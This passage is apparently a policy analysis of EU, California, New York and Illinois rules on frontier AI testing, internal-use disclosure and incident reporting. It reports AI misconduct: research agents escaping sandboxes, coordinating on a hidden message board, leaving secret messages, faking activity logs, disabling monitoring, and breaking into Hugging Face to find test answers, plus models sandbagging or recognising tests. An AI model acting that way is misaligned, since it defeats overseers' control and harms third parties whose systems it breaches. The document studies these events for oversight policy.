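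DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison, finds that Illinois generally chose the more robust version where California and New York differed. An exception is the description of the framework, where Illinois kept California's milder term, "approaches".

### Article 55 and the Model Report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but the Article doesn't specify particular tests. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

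The GPAI Code's safety chapter sets out procedures for meeting these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

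*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, includes a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's computing threshold within a few years.

Each signatory must have a Safety and Security Framework, which resembles California's but leaves the developer less discretion. For most risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. At least once a year, it must also assess whether it has followed its framework and record any failures.

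Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code sets no threshold in deaths or dollars for any of them. The state laws' definition includes nothing equivalent to manipulation, though an agent that talks to millions of customers might be well suited to manipulating them.

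The developer sets out its findings in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model enters the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, provided that an interim version arrives without delay. The report must contain, among other things:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
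- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the developer ran and scored each test
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the principles the model should follow and its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation
- the safeguards and their limitations
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

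An official could use this report to reconstruct much of the developer's reasoning and disagree with it, which is usually not possible with the state laws' summaries. Developers must update the report if the justification weakens. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

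### What the EU Code requires for agents

The safety chapter applies to models, not to finished AI systems, which fall under other rules. But because other software can change how dangerous a model is, developers should still consider, under the chapter, the software into which a customer may build the model, as far as they can foresee it. The European Commission's guidance on agents refers companies to several of these passages.

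The Code lists possible sources of systemic risk that developers must consider when they identify risks. These include a model's abilities to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools and evade human oversight. They also include circumstances outside the model, such as its access to other AI systems or critical infrastructure, and how closely humans supervise it.

When testing a model, developers must give it "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" to what they expect it to have in use. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it take many steps, call tools and try again after a failure. Developers must consider the products they plan to put the model in and, as far as they know, how customers already use similar models. A developer that expects its model to run programming agents therefore cannot rely on tests in which the model only answers questions.

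The Code also gives additional tools and material changes in how a model is used as examples of reasons to update the Model Report, if they undermine the case that the risks are acceptable. This covers the bank-account example better than SB 53 does. The developer must finish the new assessment before a deliberate change reaches the market.

Other passages are weaker. Safeguards for groups of interacting agents, such as ways to identify which model is acting, appear only as examples of what a developer might do. The provider must keep a detailed description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, but only as far as it knows, and it may know nothing about the €200 refund limit in the complaints agent. The Commission has included the safety and security of agents in a call for tenders for outside technical help, which suggests it doesn't consider the existing methods sufficient.

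### What stays confidential

The EU gives regulators far more information than the states do, but guarantees the public less. Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework, and may redact the Model Report only if national security law requires it. They publish summaries of both "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove from the summaries sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

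| Information | Three US states | EU, under the GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| Results of risk assessments | Public summary | Full results to the AI Office; high-level public description if necessary |
| Samples from the tests | Not required | AI Office |
| Developer's system prompt | Not required | AI Office |
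| Detailed justification of the risk as acceptable | Not required | AI Office |

For the largest American developers, the two approaches complement each other, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations needs a public report in California whatever the company decides in Europe. But a model between the two thresholds may have no public report. For example, a company that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations may have to send a long Model Report to Brussels, but no state law applies, and the company may conclude that the Code does not require a public summary.

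There are good reasons for confidentiality. A full description of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could serve as instructions, and developers may be more candid with the AI Office if it cannot publish their answers. But the retailer and its software firm benefit from the confidential material only if the AI Office acts on it.

### Why a published result may say little

No law in the EU or the three states sets a minimum set of tests, so two developers can both report that a model stayed below their thresholds even if one used much harder tests than the other. The GPAI Code requires state-of-the-art methods and some open-ended testing, but it names specific methods only as examples. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Legislators dropped its testing disclosure requirements, among other parts, when they wrote SB 53, according to Future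 of Privacy Forum.

A test result also depends on the setup around the model. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking exercise in 5% of attempts. If its scaffolding allows 50 attempts and each has the same independent chance, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). A developer could truthfully publish either figure. Without the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, a reader cannot tell how dangerous the model would be if an attacker kept trying.

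The instructions given to a model can also change its test results. The GPAI Code lists prompt engineering, the careful wording of instructions, among the ways to bring out what a model can do. Suppose a developer tests its model with a detailed instruction to report every obstacle, such as a missing file, and publishes a good result. A firm that builds its own agent on the model does not automatically get that instruction. If the firm writes a weaker one, its complaints agent might close a case without mentioning that it never found the order.

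Test recognition is a harder problem because better reporting alone does not solve it. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Suppose the model in the invented sandbox test also wrote, in 90% of scenarios, that it might be in a test.

This would change how to interpret the 4% from the weakened sandbox. The fall from 30% may mean that the developer trained the model to respect boundaries, that the model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, or both. The 90% is not enough to tell which, since a model can consider that it is in a test and act no differently. But the published percentage measures how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and it may have much less reason to suspect one in a customer's order system.

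None of the state laws requires a developer to report how often a model detected that it was being tested. The GPAI Code comes closer by listing a model's ability to detect evaluation as a source of systemic risk. It also requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during tests, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

The samples in the Model Report may help with this, but only for common behaviour. If a model mentions a possible test in 90% of transcripts, five random transcripts will almost certainly include an example. If it breaks a rule in 4% of them, the chance that none of the five shows it is about 82% (0.96^5). The Code partly compensates by requiring developers to add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for many more.

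### The case for leaving the tests open

A fixed list of tests would make models easier to compare, but it would soon become outdated. A test that separates safe from dangerous models one year may be too easy the next, and legislators cannot rewrite a statute that quickly. Developers would also know the questions in advance and could train for them, deliberately or not. A list written for chatbots would probably omit a test of how an agent behaves in a weakened sandbox.

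The GPAI Code's recitals say that methods for making general-purpose AI models safe are still developing, so a developer that can show equal or better results by more efficient means should receive credit for doing so. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an evidence dilemma, because governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

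These are good reasons not to write tests into statutes, but weaker reasons not to require developers to disclose how they ran them. A rule could let developers choose their tests and require them to publish the tools and instructions the model had, the number of attempts, and how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested. These details would stay useful as the tests changed, and most would reveal little to an attacker. The Model Report already contains much of this information, but it is confidential. In the United States, New York's regulator looks best placed to require publication, because it can write rules without a new statute.

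## What must be disclosed about models used only inside the company?

Developers must issue a transparency report when they release a model, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one. For such models, California requires large frontier developers to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York and Illinois have copied this requirement with some changes. The EU asks for some precautions before release, but its main reporting requirement starts when a model enters the market.

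### Agents inside the laboratory

Developers use their own agents extensively. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model then available only to selected customers, Anthropic wrote that it used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. The complaints agent can refund €200 to the wrong person, but an agent with access to a developer's own systems could do damage that is much harder to spot. Anthropic's report covers the risk that a model tampers with those systems, for example by altering the results of safety research. Nobody would be hurt immediately, but the company might later release a dangerous model because it trusted the altered results.

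Outsiders cannot examine the strongest of these models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic used heavily for agentic work. Anthropic said it had become less confident in its risk assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal,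 which would mean no transparency reports on them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Internal models also sometimes run with fewer safeguards. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had turned off its filters against high-risk hacking for the internal test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi lists another case from the company's August report, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

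Some internal use of models without filters is unavoidable, since a developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if a filter stops every attempt. But tests of the public product, with its filters on, may then be weak evidence of how agents inside the company behave.

### California's summaries

SB 53, in the copy published by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and tells the office about in writing. The office does not have to agree to the schedule, so a developer could try to report once a year and argue that this was reasonable.

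The office already accepts the summaries through a secure portal, which Cal OES describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law does not specify what the summaries must contain, so a developer could perhaps write: "We assessed two internal models for hacking and evasion of control. Neither reached our thresholds." The developer would not have to name the models, say how many agents ran on them or list what those agents could change. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk still applies.

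Only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries, and the public records law exempts them from disclosure. The office and the attorney general may share critical safety incident reports and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The provision that allows this sharing does not mention internal-use summaries, and the office's yearly report to the legislature and the governor covers only incidents. Legislators considering whether to tighten SB 53 may therefore have no way to read the summaries.

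The public gets only the frontier AI framework, which must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that the model evades oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the oversight provision to growing concern about AI systems evading their controls.

SB 53 defines neither "internal use" nor "extensively". Use by Anthropic's contractors is a borderline case. Giving them access to a model for development is not a release, so their chats with it don't require a transparency report. These chats probably count as internal use, but the statute doesn't specify this.

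The revenue threshold leaves a clearer gap. A research company with billions in investment but no sales does not have to provide summaries unless its affiliates' revenue puts it over the threshold, even if its internal agents are highly capable.

### New York and Illinois

The other two states use nearly the same words for the duty but give their agencies more control over the schedule.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
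|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Usual schedule | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
| Who decides on a different schedule | The developer | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, if the agency agrees |
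| Who may read them | Staff with a specific need to know | Staff authorised to know | Staff with a specific need to know, including the attorney general's |
| Passing them to other authorities | Not mentioned | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

The most useful difference is New York's rule on sharing. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office may send the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. The summaries remain exempt from public records requests once shared. The bill's general exemption for the summaries cites the section on public documents instead of the one that creates the duty, but the intent to exempt them is clear enough.

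In Illinois, the yearly audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the duty, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. An auditor could therefore compare the summaries with the company's internal assessments. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The Act sets no separate date for the summaries, so they are presumably due from January 2027, a year before the audits begin.

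### What the EU expects before release

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission before the model is finished. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the duty arises when providers know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The notification may give the AI Office early warning that a model exists, but it does not describe how the company uses the model.

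The GPAI Code adds duties for its signatories. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the time before release. Kennedys, a law firm, says providers should run lighter evaluations at trigger points during that lifecycle. The full process is more closely tied to release. CSET says developers must complete it whenever they make a major deployment decision, such as putting a new model on the EU market or significantly updating an existing one.

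The Code also requires signatories to protect a model against theft throughout its lifecycle, until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, but this exemption should rarely apply to a company's strongest internal model.

If a signatory trains a model like Model 2 and never sells it, the developer may have to notify the Commission. Under the Code, it is also expected to evaluate the model and protect the parameters. But the Model Report is due only when a model enters the market, and it is unclear how far the AI Act applies to testing before then. The EU therefore expects developers to do some assessment but does not require regular reports on internal use. California does require regular reports, but it sets no minimum for the assessment.

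### The reward for assessing less

Arnold and Llerena argue that this second arrangement creates a perverse incentive. If a company must report only the assessments it makes, and no rule sets out what they must include, it gains by making fewer or less rigorous ones.

Suppose two developers have equally capable internal agents. One tests its agents every month, finds that an agent has disabled part of its own monitoring, and must include this in its next summary. The other sends only the results of a staff questionnaire. An official comparing the two summaries would probably worry more about the first developer, even though it was more careful.

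A company that has promised monthly tests in its framework breaks the law if it skips them, which weakens the incentive. It is less clear how much a company must promise. The Carnegie Endowment says the company must explain in its framework which assessments and safeguards it has in place for internal use and why it considers them adequate. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly describes a looser requirement, that developers explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. The statute only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the subject, which is closer to the looser reading.

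A developer that sells a model also gains less from skipping risk assessments, because it must summarise them when it releases the model. And a company has its own reasons to test agents that can edit its code. The incentive to skip assessments is therefore strongest for a developer that has a vague framework and never intends to release its model.

Even then, a company is more likely to produce a thinly supported assessment than none. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's conclusion, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk from its models automating research. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Because most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

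Anthropic disclosed the survey and METR could criticise it, so the case is not an example of evasion. But a confidential summary of such a survey would satisfy SB 53's wording just as well as a summary of six months of testing would. The Illinois audit would not necessarily help, because an auditor can hardly fault a company for omitting a test that neither the law nor the company's own framework requires.

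### Periodic reports with a minimum content

Arnold and Llerena want regular reports on models that are not public, with minimum requirements for what companies assess. They cite METR and other evaluators, who argue that periodic reporting saves time and removes the pressure to rush an assessment before a launch. Periodic reporting also suits the way developers work. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. A full report on each would take a lot of work, but a quarterly report could cover every model the company's agents currently use.

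They do not spell out the minimum, but some of the questions they raise about the Hugging Face break-in would suit a routine report as well. Adapted for internal agents, a report might have to state:

- which models the agents run on, and whether each is stronger than the company's public models
- what the agents can change without a person's approval
- which safeguards from the public version are switched off, and why
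- how much of the agents' work the company monitors
- how often an agent acted outside its permitted environment, and how long the company took to notice
- what the company tested, and what it still does not know

Figures on how often agents leave their permitted environment are currently hard to get. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic how many times its internally deployed models had done this in the past year. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not addressed the question.

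Cost is the most obvious objection, though not a very strong one for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. SiliconANGLE notes that Anthropic already publishes risk reports voluntarily every three to six months. Between February and August 2026, it raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk of a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. With annual reports, this change could have gone unreported for months. The minimum assessment would be the expensive part, particularly if the state prescribed tests that soon became too easy. Requiring facts about access, safeguards and monitoring would cost less, because a well-run company should already have them.

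Disclosure rules may burden governments more than companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to manage their risks while public bodies verify their claims. It finds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Reading a few dozen summaries a year is manageable, but checking them against models that nobody outside the company can use requires technical staff and access.

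Developers also have reason to worry that a report on internal models could show competitors how far ahead a company is and which research it has handed over to agents. Arnold and Llerena accept that companies need firm guarantees of confidentiality, and suggest letting them anonymise and aggregate some reports. But there are so few large frontier developers that an official could often guess which company a report described.

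The security objection is more serious. A list of the controls that each company's agents have evaded would give thieves and foreign intelligence services good reason to break into the agency that holds it. This supports strictly limiting access and leaving technical details out of routine reports. Yet Arnold and Llerena point out that a state usually lacks the expertise and authority to deal with a threat to national security, so keeping the reports within a state agency wastes much of their value. New York's rule is a reasonable compromise, since the office can pass a worrying summary to federal officials without making it public.

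## When must a US developer report an incident involving an agent?

California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. Most incidents count only if they injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic damage. An incident that harms nobody counts only if the model deceived its own developer and further conditions are met. No federal law requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, California's emergency office concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

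### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three states share one definition, which appears in the full text of California's law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- Stolen or altered weights: somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
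- Loss of control: a frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophe still means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For incidents involving model weights or loss of control, an injury to one person is enough, and the statute doesn't require it to be serious. The invented cases below show some odd results of these rules. All the agents in them run on frontier models.

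| Invented incident | Must the developer report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The complaints agent pays €3 million in refunds to the wrong customers | No | No injury, and the loss is far below $1 billion |
| An agent running warehouse machinery ignores a stop command, and a worker breaks a finger | Probably | Bodily injury, if ignoring the command counts as loss of control |
| An agent destroys a bank's records and causes $900 million in damage | No, unless it also deceived the developer | No injury, and the loss is below $1 billion |
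| A thief copies a frontier model's weights and sells them | No | Nobody has been hurt yet |
| A coding agent falsifies a log to hide that it switched off its own monitoring | Perhaps | Depends on whether this demonstrates increased catastrophic risk |

The theft is the most surprising omission, since a buyer could run the stolen model without any of the developer's safeguards. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition, which covers a theft of weights even if the only harm is property damage. But that definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and does not affect what the company must report.

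Only the frontier developer has a duty to report. Under these laws, a small software firm that built the warehouse agent on someone else's model does not have to tell the developer about the broken finger, and the developer must report the injury only if it finds out. Anyone may file a report voluntarily. In California, they can do so through the Cal OES portal that also takes the summaries on internal use. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the others.

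### Deadlines and contents

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's text both require developers to report an incident within 72 hours. California gives them much longer.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe it | Knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
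| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
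| State's first yearly summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

When the reporting period starts could matter as much as how long it lasts. In California, a company still investigating whether its agent deceived anyone could argue that it has not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the period.

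The report itself can be very short. It needs the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also want to know whether the incident was associated with internal use. Illinois includes that item in its reporting form but not in its list of what the developer must disclose. A developer could probably satisfy all three states with this:

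"On 3 March 2027, a coding agent used inside the company falsified its activity log to hide that it had switched off its monitoring. We are reporting this as deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

The developer would not have to name the model, say how long the monitoring was off or explain what the agent did in the meantime. If the developer learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to.

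All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Each state instead publishes a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of agency reports, lists California's first summary as due on 1 January 2027. That summary covers only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, so it will contain little if developers have filed few reports.

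### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, is the best test of the definition so far. OpenAI, the company responsible, gives its fullest account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. That account traces the attack to May, when OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release.

OpenAI had intended many of the agents in these training runs to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, one of them left a note in a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the service as a message board, where they also exchanged ways to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next stage did not know the board existed or understand how much the agents were cooperating.

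That stage was an outage that the agents' activity caused on 4 July. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, removed the agents' access and later rebuilt the service, which erased the board. The company then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board.

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 10 and 13 July, they broke into its systems using login details that did not belong to them and previously unknown software flaws. They obtained further credentials and a limited amount of private data.

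Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that found that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Most of the agents did not need the attack, because they already had an answer that OpenAI's version of the test would have accepted, but they believed it would not be enough.

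Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the alert to the intrusion a day later and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) later updated its statement to add that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

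Anthropic later investigated its own models and found that several had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and hacked into companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Meta then found similar behaviour by its own models. Mission Local writes that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and that SB 53 covered none of these incidents either.

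### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Only California's law was in force in July. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so it was not a catastrophe under the statute. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the statute counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Incidents involving a model's weights also require an injury. OpenAI therefore had to report the attack only if it met every element of the deception part of the definition.

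Arnold and Llerena went through these elements in July and concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report. One reason was that they doubted the agents had deceived the company. The agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later findings largely resolve that doubt. According to Mission Local's summary of the METR and Redwood investigation, agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log comes very close to deceiving a developer's monitoring. OpenAI has also published extracts from the agents' reasoning, in which some acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but knowing that an action breaks the rules is not deception. A court would still want to know which logs the agents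 altered and whether OpenAI relied on them.

The next element is the exclusion for tests. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour is deceiving the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably fell outside the exclusion. METR's guide to frontier AI regulations likewise applies the exclusion to tests designed to elicit deceptive behaviour. KQED reads it more broadly and writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

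KQED's reading seems wrong, though it is convenient for developers, who run many tests. A developer could reply that a hacking test invites agents to evade controls. That argument would be stronger if a tester had asked for an escape, as a researcher did with an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. It also can't cover everything that OpenAI's agents did, because the message board began during training, which is not an evaluation.

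The hardest element to establish is increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that this attack was far from causing catastrophic harm. But the statute requires a demonstration of increased risk, not actual catastrophic harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk lists both kinds of conduct. Hundreds of them also cooperated for days before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

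However, the statute doesn't specify the baseline for an increase in risk. The attack demonstrated a large increase if the baseline is what OpenAI already knew about its models. But if the baseline is the risk the models already posed, the attack may only have revealed an existing danger.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view, telling a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". In their memo for policymakers, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also thought it likely fell short in all three states. But Snow spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Now that the falsified logs are public, the case for a duty to report is stronger than it looked in July, though the catastrophic-risk requirement still makes it uncertain. Only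 the attorney general can sue over a violation, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

A mandatory report would have added little. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due by 4 August. A few sentences could have met the requirement, and OpenAI disclosed much more than that on 21 July. According to KQED, a spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

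Voluntary disclosure is weak because the company decides what outsiders may examine. METR and Redwood could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question.

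### Securities, privacy and consumer law

Older US laws, written without AI agents in mind, also sometimes require disclosure. Separate rules require certain incidents to be reported to the European Commission. CNA's September 2026 explainer describes the main US requirements that might apply.

Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a public company that judges a cybersecurity incident to be material, meaning important to its investors, has four business days to disclose it. The company must describe what happened and when, how far the incident reached and how it is likely to affect the business. Because the test is whether the incident matters to the company's own investors, a very large developer could conclude that a break-in at a much smaller firm need not be disclosed. The rules do not apply to developers without publicly traded shares.

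All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator. Federal law adds duties for industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws come closest to covering the complaints agent. If it sent one customer's bank details to another, the retailer might have to tell the affected customer, even though no frontier AI law would apply. The retailer might not have to say that an AI agent caused the leak.

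In the Hugging Face case, breach laws would mainly apply to Hugging Face, which held the data. OpenAI said that none of its own customers' data was affected. The company whose agents carried out an attack may therefore have fewer disclosure obligations than the victim.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised its test environments as secure while concealing known escapes, the FTC could treat this as deception. But this power does not create a duty to report incidents, and a company that makes few claims about its safeguards gives the FTC less to challenge. Prosecutors could also use existing computer-crime or fraud laws if a company recklessly let its agents commit a crime, but prosecution comes long after a warning would have been useful.

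CNA concludes that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there is no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. An example would be an agent that breaks out of its environment, accesses nothing of value and returns.

### The case for narrow triggers

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This limit makes some sense, because an office that receives thousands of reports about minor misbehaviour may overlook a serious one. Misbehaviour is common. Arnold and Llerena quote a METR finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests, often flagrantly. If developers had to report every attempt, a single large round of testing could produce more reports than the office could read in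 a year.

A company can also tell within hours whether somebody has been physically injured, but it might need weeks of reading transcripts to decide whether an agent was deceptive or merely confused. A vague reporting duty with a 72-hour deadline could take security staff away from containing an attack to help lawyers decide whether to report it.

A narrow reporting duty was probably the most that California could enact in 2025, since Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The California State Assembly's committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that SB 53 was still strong and that the aim had been a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

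### The case for reporting near misses

Arnold and Llerena object to the injury requirements because a government doesn't need a special reporting system to find out that 50 people have died. They argue that states should learn about the most serious failures, such as stolen weights or a loss of control, even if they cause no harm. They also find the deception category circular. A developer must establish that its agent was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased before it has to report, but reporting is meant to gather the information needed to answer such questions.

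The events at OpenAI support them. Suppose California had required a report whenever an agent gained internet access that its developer had tried to block. OpenAI's internal team saw this happen in late May, so with a 15-day limit, the report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

The length of the deadline would also have mattered. If the reporting period had started only on 5 July, when the security team opened its incident, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 8 July, two days before the agents began using Hugging Face accounts. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in.

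Such a report would more plausibly have helped inside the company, since a state official reading it would probably not have stopped the attack. Somebody would have had to write the report, ask the internal team what it had seen and get a senior manager to approve the text. The people handling the July outage might then have known about the message board. OpenAI admits that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and says it now has clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern.

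Near-miss reports would also help show how often agents escape. When KQED published its article in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. Meta later disclosed one too, which shows that a developer's silence was weak evidence that it had had no failures. Under a voluntary system, companies that look for problems and publish them get letters from Congress, while a company that says nothing appears safer.

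The objection about volume is the most serious, but it applies mainly to a rule that covers every attempt to cheat. A better rule would list events that a company can observe without judging what an agent intended. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask companies how often an internal agent has done any of these things:

- escaped or expanded its sandbox
- entered a system to which it had no access
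- obtained credentials that nobody had issued to it
- evaded or disabled monitoring
- changed its own permissions

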